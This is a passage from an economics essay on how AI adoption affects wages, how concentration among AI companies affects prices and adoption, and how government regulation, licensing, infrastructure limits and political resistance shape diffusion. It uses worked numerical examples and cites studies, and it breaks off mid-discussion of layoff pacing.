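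The worker's pay has fallen by a quarter, although the worker still has the job and the firm hasn't used AI. A growth model that lowers wages only as the diffusion share rises would miss this drop and overstate the labor share in the years when AI is capable but companies are slow to adopt it.

Technology can also help workers bargain. In the model in *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023), automation can weaken workers' bargaining power, while faster productivity growth strengthens it by making it more valuable for firms to fill jobs. The second effect fits the late 1990s well.

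Direct evidence that machines have weakened unions comes from robots. *Unions and robots* used data on American congressional districts from 2004 to 2014 and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered union membership and made members of Congress 2 percentage points less likely to vote with the unions. The paper proposes that robots made skilled workers more productive and so gave them less to gain from union activity, which is a different reason from the one in the example. No comparable study exists yet for AI agents.

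In the example, both sides of the argument are partly right. Strong unions could win the worker more than half of the gap between the price of AI and the 20 that other employers would pay, and low unemployment could raise that 20. So the institute's policies would help as long as AI costs more than the worker could earn elsewhere. But the gap shrinks each time AI gets cheaper. Once AI can do the job for 20 or less, even a very strong union could only delay replacement or negotiate severance pay.

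In the same webinar, the Economic Policy Institute proposed redistributing ownership if AI does cause unprecedented job losses, because the gains would go to the owners of the AI and of the businesses that profit from it.

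## How the concentration of AI companies affects prices and adoption

In the bargaining example, a worker's pay fell from 30 to 22.50 because AI could do the job for 25. That price depends partly on who sells the AI. When many companies sell equivalent AI, competition pushes the price toward the cost of supplying it, but a company without close rivals can charge more.

Growth models mostly leave out market power. Korinek and colleagues set the markup at zero, and *GATE* has no market structure. Adding market power would lower the diffusion share, because higher prices would deter some firms from adopting AI, and would give AI companies part of the savings that users would otherwise keep. It could also change how fast AI improves, since profits fund research but a company without rivals has less reason to do it.

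### What a single seller would charge

Suppose AI saves a firm 10 on a task, before the firm pays for the AI, and supplying the AI costs 2. Integrating AI into a firm's work also costs between 0 and 10 per task, with firms spread evenly across that range. A firm adopts AI if the price plus its integration cost is less than 10.

Under competition the price is 2, so every firm with an integration cost below 8 adopts, which is 80 percent of them. A monopolist that charges p sells to a fraction (10 − p)/10 of firms and earns p − 2 from each. Its profit per firm in the market is

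(p − 2)(10 − p)/10,

which is highest at a price of 6. Only firms with an integration cost below 4 then adopt, or 40 percent.

The table gives the results for 100 firms with one task each. In the row with four sellers, each seller decides how much AI to supply, given what the others supply.

| | Price | Firms adopting | Gain to users | Profit to sellers | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI saves 10, competition | 2 | 80% | 320 | 0 | 320 |
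| AI saves 10, four sellers | 3.60 | 64% | 205 | 102 | 307 |
| AI saves 10, one seller | 6 | 40% | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| AI saves 10, one seller with a separate price for each firm | 2 to 10 | 80% | 0 | 320 | 320 |
| AI saves 20, competition | 2 | 100% | 1,300 | 0 | 1,300 |
| AI saves 20, one seller | 11 | 90% | 405 | 810 | 1,215 |

Monopoly halves adoption but reduces the total gain by only a quarter, because the firms it deters from adopting have the highest integration costs and the least to gain. A modeler who halved the diffusion share without changing the gain per task would therefore overstate the loss.

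A monopolist that knew each firm's integration cost could charge every firm the most it would pay. Adoption would return to 80 percent, and the seller would take the entire gain. AI companies do a little of this by selling cheap and expensive models side by side. In the model in *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, the established seller responds to a cheap open competitor by cutting prices for mid-range users, while high-value users keep paying for premium models.

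The example also ignores the cost of creating the AI. At a price of 2, sellers have nothing left to pay for research, so under perfect competition the AI that firms can buy would probably be worse.

The last two rows matter most for forecasts. When AI saves 20 instead of 10, even a monopolist sells to 90 percent of firms, but it still takes two thirds of the total gain. As AI improves, monopoly slows adoption less and less but still affects who benefits.

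### Why training costs favor a few companies

A company has to spend heavily on training a leading model before it sells anything, while serving one more customer costs comparatively little. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) examine how this pushes the market toward concentration. They think the market may be a natural monopoly, which one company can supply more cheaply than several. They also worry that the market could tip, with one company's lead growing until nobody can catch up, and that AI companies could combine with their suppliers or with the businesses that use their models.

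In the example, suppose training a model costs 100. A monopolist selling to 100 firms would earn 160, enough to cover that cost. Two competing sellers would earn only 71 each and lose money, so the market has room for only one. If the market grew to 1,000 firms, seven sellers could break even. If training costs also grew tenfold, there would again be room for only one.

The number of AI companies therefore depends on whether training costs grow faster than sales, and those costs are growing very fast. Korinek estimated that the effective computing power used for training grows about tenfold a year, according to Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This spending includes the cost of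 serving customers, which rises with sales and doesn't keep rivals out the way training costs do.

Economies of scale can also speed up AI progress. One company with all the sales can afford a larger training run than any of four companies with a quarter of the sales each, so concentration could raise the gain per task even as it raises the price.

### How quickly rivals learn from the leaders

A company's lead lasts only until others learn to do the same thing. The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates have argued that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leading American firms to those behind them. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) lists this slowdown among the possible causes of rising industry concentration.

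When copying gets harder, firms that fall behind have less chance of catching up and may stop trying. The leader can then raise its prices, and with no close competitor, it has less reason to improve its product. In a growth model, the gain per task would then grow more slowly, which could eventually do much more harm than high prices.

Know-how still spreads quickly among AI companies. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. One reason is distillation, in which a company trains a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. Imitation would become harder if the leading companies kept their best models for internal use.

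Know-how also has to spread among the firms that use AI. In Firooz and colleagues' model, adopting AI carries a fixed cost, so large firms adopt first and take customers from small ones. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win some of those customers back. Concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. The researchers estimate that about 18 percent of American firms now use it, and they expect concentration to fall. Because 18 percent is so close to the peak, a small error in the estimate could reverse the prediction.

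The data fit the pattern reasonably well. Between 2010 and 2018, in industries where the share of job ads listing AI skills grew one standard deviation faster, the top firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. From 2019 to 2025 there was no such relationship. The comparison covers fewer than 90 industries, and job ads are only a rough guide to how much AI a firm uses.

Markups in these industries rose with AI use in both periods. In the model, cheaper AI lowers the costs of the firms that use it, and they keep some of the savings instead of cutting prices. Fierce competition among AI companies therefore doesn't guarantee that the savings reach consumers.

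### How markups move income from wages to profits

In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does a piece of work for about 64 percent of what it used to cost. If AI does the work alone and the whole 64 cents on the dollar pays for the AI, a 20 percent markup raises the price to 77 cents. The user's saving then drops from 36 cents to 23, and the AI company receives the other 13. The work still takes the same chips and electricity, so the total gain per task is unchanged.

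A monopolist could take at most the full 36 cents that AI saves on the dollar without losing customers. AI does about 9 percent of paid work on its own in this scenario, and wages are 60 percent of income, so the limit is about 2 percent of national income. In the extreme scenario, AI does 27 percent of paid work on its own and saves 55 cents on the dollar, so the limit is about 9 percent. Actual markups would be smaller, because buyers have alternatives and some would stop using AI.

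AI companies pay little of their revenue to their own employees. Anthropic takes in roughly $14 million of revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Much of this money goes to chips and data centers rather than profit, so the owners of chipmakers may collect rents that a modeler would look for at the AI companies.

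A high price for AI can also protect workers. If the seller in the bargaining example raised its price from 25 to 28, the worker's wage would rise from 22.50 to 24, because the employer's alternative, AI, would cost more. A monopolist can therefore keep some wages higher for a while, though the worker also pays more for everything that other firms make with AI.

### Could concentration prevent an AI growth take-off?

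In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a much worse outcome, in which AI produces extreme concentration and no growth take-off, and GDP may even shrink. The essay presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but catastrophic, and argues for it without a formal model.

In this scenario, governments afraid of falling behind China finance AI companies, exempt them from rules on land, energy and data, and limit competition among them. With cheap capital and light regulation, the companies buy up energy suppliers, chipmakers and firms that make AI products. They also raise prices for customers that have reorganized around their AI.

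Once robots and AI can do the work, their owners no longer need workers and stop supporting public schools, health care and welfare. Wealthy families use robots to produce what they want at home, outside the market and untaxed. Other people see AI outperform them and stop learning skills, which makes AI look even better by comparison.

The price increase is the most convincing step. It is the hold-up problem again, with the AI company making the demands instead of the workers. In the pricing example, a firm with an integration cost of 5 gains 3 by adopting AI at a price of 2. Once it has spent the 5, it will keep buying at any price below 10, but at a price of 9 it ends up 4 worse off than if it had never adopted. A firm that has dismissed the people who used to do the work is in an even weaker position. Fear of a future monopoly can therefore slow adoption even while AI is cheap.

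But the seller can raise its price this far only if customers can't switch. Carvalho assumes that the leading companies act together and that every alternative is clearly worse. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, makes such a price increase harder because a firm that runs its own copy doesn't depend on the developer's prices. The essay accepts that cheap AI would reduce the danger, and says the Chinese company DeepSeek made cheap AI more likely when it released a strong open model in January 2025. It adds that profits might then go to companies that sell AI applications, as internet profits went to Google and Facebook rather than to the companies that built the network.

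The argument that concentration would make growth collapse is much weaker. In the simplest case Trammell and Korinek describe, growth comes from owners reinvesting output in more machines, and the number of owners doesn't affect it. Very rich owners would probably save a larger share of their income, which would speed up growth. Weak consumer demand might interrupt this growth, but concentration alone wouldn't. If wealthy families had robots grow their food and build their houses, statisticians would record less GDP even though the food and houses still existed. Part of the shrinkage the essay describes is therefore production that GDP no longer counts.

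Carvalho's argument about lost skills is also hard to reconcile with the argument that owners no longer need workers. Losing skills reduces output only while people still do tasks that limit output. If machines can do everything, the loss may be a human disaster, but it hardly affects growth. Both arguments would matter only if AI discouraged people from learning for a long period while still being unable to replace them.

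That could happen. A student who reads that AI beats 85 percent of competitive programmers may well decide not to learn programming. But the essay's examples of a wider collapse, the decline of literacy after the fall of Rome and the damage colonialism did to indigenous societies, had causes very different from competition with a better tool. Carvalho also acknowledges that people could lose skills, and owners could stop depending on workers, without a concentrated AI industry. The essay makes a stronger case that concentration would change who holds power and income than that it would stop growth.

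### How much competition AI companies face

Falling prices suggest that no company has had much time to exploit a lead. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks, which fell by 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

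Falling prices don't prove that a market is competitive. A monopolist also cuts its price when its costs fall, though by less than the fall in costs. In the example, it would cut its price only from 6 to 5 even if supplying AI became free. Some of the decline may also come from investors covering AI companies' losses. As *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* points out, price cuts from competition stop once prices reach costs, while technical progress can continue.

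Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell by 66 percent a quarter when that level was new and by half as much two years later. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology push the price down. If so, AI companies have monopoly power but lose it within months.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. During 2025 the number of organizations with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85. Almost all the newcomers offered open models, and the number of developers of closed models stayed at ten from April onward. This fits the argument about training costs, since publishing a model has remained much easier than joining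 the group that sells leading ones.

The leading AI models and companies change often. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60 percent of the text processed there, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 percent early in the year, Google's later passed 40 percent, and xAI took customers from both after August. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately startups and programmers, and Demirer and colleagues warn that these shares don't represent the global market. The shares are also a year old and may be out of date.

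In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek were 54 and 79 points behind the leader. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the leader's answer to Alibaba's about 58 percent of the time. The gap may be wider on long, difficult projects, which people can't judge from a single answer.

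Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Even so, their share on OpenRouter was only about 25 percent in January 2025, and after rising to 45 percent in August it fell back to 25 percent by December. Many buyers are evidently willing to pay about ten times as much for something benchmarks don't measure, perhaps reliability, privacy or support, which gives sellers of closed models pricing power. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, considers open models less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear, because the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of ability.

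Some of the cheaper alternatives come from China. DeepSeek's models handled 20 percent of the text processed on OpenRouter at their peak in mid-2025, though the figures don't show how much of that came from American companies. Demirer and colleagues found that customers could also buy access to 14 of the open models from ten or more competing companies. A closed-model company that tried to exploit its customers would lose some of them to open models, unless the government restricted the use of those models.

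It is less clear whether customers would leave quickly. By mid-2025 about half the firms in the Microsoft data used more than one model in a given month, up from a quarter two years earlier. But most of those firms gave more than 90 percent of their work to one model. They seem to try alternatives without relying on them, so switching quickly could be harder than the rapid turnover among leading models suggests.

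### How far concentration slows adoption and who gains from it

When costs fall this fast, a constant markup delays lower prices. If AI always sells for three times its cost, as in the monopoly example, and the cost falls 13-fold a year, the price reaches any given level about five months later than it would under competition. If the cost falls fivefold a year, the delay is about eight months.

A five-month delay along the whole curve in the substantial scenario would lower the diffusion share at the start of 2030 from 40 to about 35 percent, and the TFP gain from 3.2 to 2.8 percent. This probably overstates the effect, since it assumes that adoption depends entirely on price. For many firms, reorganization costs more than the AI does. Demirer and colleagues also estimate that when one provider of a model charges 10 percent more, use of the model through that provider falls by only slightly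 more than 10 percent in the short run. Some of those customers buy from another provider, so total use of AI should respond even less.

Concentration could slow adoption much more if it weakened the rivalry that drives costs down. If costs fell fivefold a year instead of 13-fold, a hundredfold fall would take almost three years instead of less than two, and the gap would keep growing. Larger training runs and profits spent on research would have the opposite effect. Several companies are close in quality, so the net effect is probably a small delay in adoption, but the delay would be much longer if one company gained and kept a large lead.

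Markups have a clearer effect on income. They move part of the gains from AI users, and from workers as consumers, to the owners of AI companies and their suppliers. In the extreme scenario, workers receive only 45 percent of national income even with competitive pricing. If monopoly profits took 5 percent of national income and wages and ordinary returns to capital shrank in proportion, the labor share would fall to about 43 percent.

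## How governments speed up, block or manage the spread of AI

AI companies and their customers need permission as well as affordable prices. A hospital can't let AI prescribe drugs where the law requires a doctor to prescribe them, and a data center needs a building permit and a grid connection.

Governments affect the spread of AI by regulating it, protecting people who lose from it, building or approving the infrastructure it needs, and using it in their own offices. How well they do these things depends on state capacity. A weak state can still block AI, because an agency without engineers to test a system may have to choose between approving it untested and banning it.

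### California's freeway ban on Waymo

On November 5, 2026, three driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo taxi tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo told Paoletto that the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

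Waymo's cars crash much less than people do. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, the company counts 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes than among people driving in the same places (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). For all reportable crashes, the rates were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to Smart Cities Dive.

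These averages don't show whether the cars are safe on freeways. The IIHS data end in 2024, and Waymo began offering California passengers freeway trips only in November 2025. One comparison that Electrek discusses left out highways. Waymo had also failed to stop its cars from entering closed work zones. It paused freeway rides in May and reported more than a dozen such incursions to federal regulators in June. It brought the rides back gradually from late July, and the incursions resumed.

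Regulators can't simply wait for better statistics. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would need to cover 275 million miles without a death before anyone could say with 95 percent confidence that it was no deadlier than American drivers. Waymo changes its software constantly, so many of those miles would be driven with software it had since replaced. The department has instead asked Waymo to prove that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has set no date for a decision, and the length of the ban will depend partly on how quickly its staff can check the evidence.

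The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It still provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets. In a growth model, the ban delays diffusion for one kind of driving, which hardly affects a national forecast. But it shows that one agency can halt a service in four states within days, even when the company's overall record is very good.

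### Work that the law reserves for licensed people

Occupational licensing affects far more work than any single ban. About 22 percent of employed Americans hold a license, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while about 5 percent needed one in the early 1950s. Most of these laws long predate AI, but some legislators are now applying the same principle to it, that only license holders may do certain work. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Utah, by contrast, began a pilot in January 2026 in which AI renews routine prescriptions.

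If licensing laws kept AI out of 22 percent of the work it could otherwise affect, the affected task share in Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario would fall from 0.30 to 0.234, and the TFP gain would fall from 3.2 to 2.5 percent.

That probably overstates the loss by 2030, because most licensing laws let a professional use AI as long as a person takes responsibility. Such laws instead lower the automation share, which is the share of AI work that AI does alone. If AI could only assist in the licensed 22 percent, the automation share would be about 59 percent instead of 75 percent. The productivity gain would shrink only by the time professionals spend checking the AI, and more of the income would go to them. Licensing may therefore protect the labor share more than it holds back output, at least until AI is good enough that the person checking it adds nothing.

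### Why voters, professions and rulers block technology

Economists have three main theories of why societies reject technologies that would make them richer, and each points to a different source of resistance to AI.

In *Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1992), an economy grows or stagnates depending on how many voters have skills tied to old methods. People in the model live for three periods and must work with a technology for two of them to become managers who know it well. Managers earn more when they can hire more young workers, but new technologies draw young workers away. Managers and those training to become managers therefore vote to tax new technologies out of existence. Young people and older workers who never specialized vote for growth. In a later version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996), the economy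 moves through long cycles. People who master one innovation have the next one banned, and innovation resumes only as they leave the economy.

This theory predicts that mid-career workers whose expertise AI replaces will lead the opposition to AI. But in the model, skilled people resist because they would lose their assistants, and AI can do the assistants' work. A law partner may therefore welcome software that does the work of six junior associates. The associates would object first, and the partner might join them only when AI could also do a partner's job.

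The second theory concerns groups that control the supply of something every firm needs. In *Monopoly Rights*, Prescott and Parente (1999) model an economy where one coalition of suppliers in each industry has the sole right to sell its services to firms that use a given production process. The coalition can keep that process in use even when a better one exists. Ending these monopoly rights could raise output about threefold with no more labor or capital. Prescott and Parente (1997) note in the working version that earlier studies had put the losses from monopoly at a few percent of output at most. Herrendorf (2019) applies a similar idea to insiders such as guilds, professional associations and trade unions.

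The threefold figure comes from a model meant to explain why poor countries are poor, so it doesn't measure what American doctors cost the economy. The theory predicts that AI will be adopted slowly or wastefully wherever a profession can insist on being involved. Foreign competition weakens such groups, as Parente argues in *The wealth of nations depends on how open they are*, a newspaper column on this research. A factory that doesn't adopt better machines loses customers to imports. But patients and defendants can rarely use a foreign hospital or court, so trade puts much less pressure on the professions that AI affects.

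Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, argue that a powerful group will prefer to ban a technology when it threatens the group's hold on power. They doubt that losing income is enough to explain blocking. The Luddites, skilled English weavers who broke machines, lost their livelihoods and failed to stop mechanization. And a group powerful enough to ban a technology could instead allow it and tax the profits.

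Suppose power is worth 100 to a ruler, who also earns 10 from an old technology. A new technology would wipe out the 10 but bring in 15 in taxes. If the ruler is sure to stay in power, allowing it is worth 115 and blocking it is worth 110, so the ruler allows it. Now suppose the ruler has a 90 percent chance of staying in power after blocking the technology and a 70 percent chance after allowing it. Blocking is worth 100 on average, which is 90 percent of 100 plus the 10 from the old technology, which the ruler keeps even after losing power. Allowing is worth 70 percent of 115, or 80.5, so the ruler blocks the technology even though it would have raised tax revenue.

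In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometers of railway track and Germany 5,856, while the Russian Empire had 501 and the Habsburg Empire 1,357. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the ruling elites in Russia and the Habsburg Empire resisted railways because they feared industry would bring revolution, whereas landowners in Britain and Germany expected to keep their political power. They call this explanation speculative, and the comparison can't establish the cause, since Russia was also much poorer.

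*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that leaders block new technology when they control politics but might lose that control. Leaders who face strong political competition adopt it because voters would otherwise replace them, and secure leaders adopt it because they have nothing to fear.

AI may not fit the assumption that new technology makes rulers less secure. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after episodes of unrest, and that the purchases helped suppress later protests. If AI raised the ruler's chance of staying in power to 95 percent, allowing it would be worth 109 and the ruler would adopt it. A government that fears unrest might therefore buy AI for surveillance while restricting AI that helps citizens organize. China already promotes AI in industry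 and requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

In a democracy, the theories about skills and professions seem more useful. Both predict delays and carve-outs for particular jobs more than a general ban, and the laws passed so far seem to fit that prediction.

### Whether losers can trust a promise of compensation

In all three theories, blocking happens because the winners can't credibly promise to pay the losers. Krusell and Ríos-Rull assume in their 1992 paper that governments can't commit to such payments. A state that could commit to them would remove much of the reason to resist, so spending on displaced workers might speed up the spread of AI.

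The United States would be in a weak position to offer workers retraining in return for accepting AI. Before the pandemic it spent about 0.1 percent of GDP on training, job placement and similar programs, while Denmark spent close to 2 percent. Its main program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, Trade Adjustment Assistance, stopped accepting new workers in July 2022 because Congress let its authorization lapse. The economist Benjamin Hyman found that workers who received retraining through the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who didn't. A union considering such an offer could reasonably ask how long the retraining program would survive.

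Governments need working administrative systems as well as money to support unemployed people. In March 2020 Congress wanted to replace the wages of people who lost their jobs in the pandemic. Many state unemployment offices ran computer systems too old to calculate a percentage of each person's former pay, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits. Most recipients got more than they had earned at work, while others waited weeks for their first payment. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud in pandemic unemployment benefits cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. Rapid job losses from AI would put the same offices under a similar strain.

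### Data centers, power lines and local opposition

AI runs in data centers, which need land, water and a lot of electricity. Local governments control most of the land, and residents often object to noise, higher power bills and the loss of farmland. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion in the following three months.

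These totals overstate the lost capacity, because developers eventually build many of the delayed projects and a company that can't build in one county can try the next. Delays in connecting to the grid are harder to avoid. Power plants that began operating in 2023 had typically waited almost five years after asking to connect to the American grid, compared with less than two years for plants that opened in 2008, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Some companies have responded by putting gas turbines next to their data centers.

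Shortages of computing power affect adoption mainly by raising the price of AI. Prices have been falling so fast that if shortages doubled them, they would reach any given level only three to five months later than otherwise. A permanent shortage would matter more for agents, which use much more computing power than chatbots, and for the explosive-growth models, in which output depends on building machines quickly. The economy can't double every two or three years if each round of construction has to wait five years for a power line.

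### AI inside government offices

Governments employ about 15 percent of American workers, so their own use of AI is part of the diffusion share. At 11 federal agencies that the GAO examined, AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. Like the business surveys, these counts don't measure how much work AI does.

British evidence on whether AI makes government more productive is mixed. In a trial with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant reported saving 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product over the same months and found no evidence that it made the department more productive. Old computer systems are one obstacle. A government review estimated that 28 percent of central government systems were outdated in 2024.

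Low government use of AI has a small direct effect on forecasts. If American governments used AI half as much as everyone else in the substantial scenario, the diffusion share in 2030 would be 37 percent instead of 40. The indirect effect could be larger, because private projects depend on public decisions. If engineers use AI to design power plants in half the time and drug companies use it to find twice as many candidate drugs, agencies receive more applications. If they still review each one at the old speed, they limit how many projects can go ahead, and faster work elsewhere only adds to the backlog.

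### China's AI Plus plan and the skills to spread technology

China has gone furthest in making the spread of AI an official goal. In August 2025 its State Council published the AI Plus plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It calls for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

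It's unclear what the plan's percentages measure, and a phone with an AI assistant that nobody opens could count toward them. The percentages can't be compared with a diffusion share of 40 or 60 percent, which refers to work.

Official counts of generative AI users give a rough measure of progress. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 249 million users in December 2024, or 17.7 percent of the population. The share doubled to 36.5 percent by June 2025 and reached 42.8 percent by December. The odds that a person used AI rose 2.7-fold in the half-year before the plan and 1.3-fold in the next half-year, when the plan was launched. The earlier jump came after DeepSeek's free model became popular in early 2025, which suggests that a good free product did more to increase use than a government target. If the odds kept rising at the later pace, about 68 percent of the population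 would use AI by the end of 2027, close to the plan's first target.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained most from general-purpose technologies by spreading them widely, which often matters more than inventing them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in advanced chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and used standardized machinery across many industries. In the late twentieth century, Japan competed successfully in chips and consumer electronics, while the United States trained far more people to use computers in the rest of the economy. Ding thinks broad technical education and close links between universities and firms explain much of the difference, which is a reason to look at these as well as at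 government targets.

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2023) found that China ranked much higher for inventing new technology than for spreading its use. China's average rank was about 14th in the world on measures of innovation and 47th on measures of diffusion. China's AI Plus initiative can be read as an attempt to close that gap.

Ding studies few cases, and the countries in them differed in much more than their engineering schools. China has also spread some technologies very quickly. Electric and hybrid cars grew from about 5 percent of its new car sales in 2020 to almost half in 2024, helped by subsidies and city rules on license plates. But a driver can switch to an electric car without reorganizing a company. If Ding is right, a modeler who wants to predict a country's diffusion share should look more at how many accountants, nurses and factory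 managers can put AI to use than at who has the best AI model.

### Could regulation prevent explosive growth?

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and they judge it "unlikely" that AI regulation will prevent it. Governments could restrict large training runs, forbid AI in certain activities or use copyright law to limit training data. Any of these measures could delay explosive growth, but preventing it would require nearly every country to enforce restrictions for decades.

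Almost every country would have to restrict AI for the restrictions to keep world growth slow. If a country with 5 percent of world output allowed all uses of AI and grew by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, it would produce half of the world's output within 13 years.

Enforcement would also get harder. Training a leading model today takes so much computing power that a government can find the data centers involved. But developers keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that it halves every 9 to 16 months in image recognition. At those rates, a system with the same performance would need between 180 and 10,000 times less computing power after a decade, and inspectors would have to watch far smaller facilities.

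Reserving work for people avoids this problem, since it's easier to check who runs a courtroom than who trains a model. We can also use Erdil and Besiroglu's equations to calculate how much work a law would have to reserve. The table assumes that machines do all the other tasks for almost nothing and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, as in the Korinek and Jones model.

| Share of tasks reserved for people | Limit on output if anyone can move into the reserved work | Limit if nobody can |
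|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 times today's | 10 times |
| 25% | 16 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |

At 30 percent a year, output grows fourfold in a little over five years and 16-fold in less than 11. A law that reserved a quarter of all tasks for humans would therefore still allow several years of explosive growth. The law would slow growth much more if it also kept displaced workers out of the reserved jobs, as licensing often does.

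Erdil and Besiroglu cite England as a historical parallel. During the Industrial Revolution, it banned exports of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad anyway, and England gave up the bans by the 1840s. But England was trying to stop other countries from using a technology, which is much harder than
keeping AI out of a country's own hospitals.

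Countries have kept restrictions of that kind for decades while rivals went ahead. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the president ordered its repeal only in 2025. More than 90 percent of American corn and soybeans are genetically engineered, while the European Union lets its farmers grow only one engineered crop, a type of corn approved in 1998. Germany closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023 as China was building dozens.

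Erdil and Besiroglu answer that AI is worth far more than any of these and could decide wars, so they expect its regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which they call imperfect. Yet arms control has done better than many expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. AI may be harder to control, because anyone can copy a trained model's file, while bombs need rare materials that inspectors can trace.

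Fear of falling behind can change governments' minds. Russia's rulers dropped their opposition to industry after losing the Crimean War in 1856. But Acemoglu and Robinson's figures, which set Britain's 1900 level at 100, show Russian industrial output per person rising only from 8 in 1860 to 20 in 1913, while Germany's rose from 15 to 85. Russia decided to catch up long before it had the roads, schools and courts that industry needed.

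International competition also puts more pressure on governments to loosen some rules than others. Rivalry with China gives the US federal government a strong reason to approve data centers and military AI, but very little reason for Illinois to allow chatbots to provide therapy. Competition may therefore speed up AI research much more than it raises the diffusion share in medicine, law and education.

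The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, argues that explosive growth would need entirely different institutions. China's growth of 10 percent a year started from a low base, whereas a rich country growing at 30 percent would have to override property rights and regulations on a huge scale. This is a good point about factories, housing and power lines, because nearly every country has adopted rules that slow construction, without needing to coordinate with others. The argument is weaker for software, which needs few permits. It also doesn't rule out one government rewriting its rules if the rewards were large enough.

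Current proposals to slow frontier AI are much weaker than the lasting global restrictions that Erdil and Besiroglu have in mind. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that American law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. One such wait would shift a forecast by a few months. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries signed the same month, sets no common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

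## How the speed of adoption affects job losses and unrest

A wait of 60 or 90 days hardly matters to workers, but spreading the same change over ten years instead of three can matter a great deal.

Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 claims handlers, and 70 of them retire or quit every year. AI eventually eliminates 350 of the jobs. If this takes ten years, the insurer needs 35 fewer people each year, so it hires 35 replacements instead of 70 and lays off nobody. If it takes two and a half years, the insurer needs 140 fewer each year. It stops hiring and still has to lay off 70 people a year, or 175 in total.

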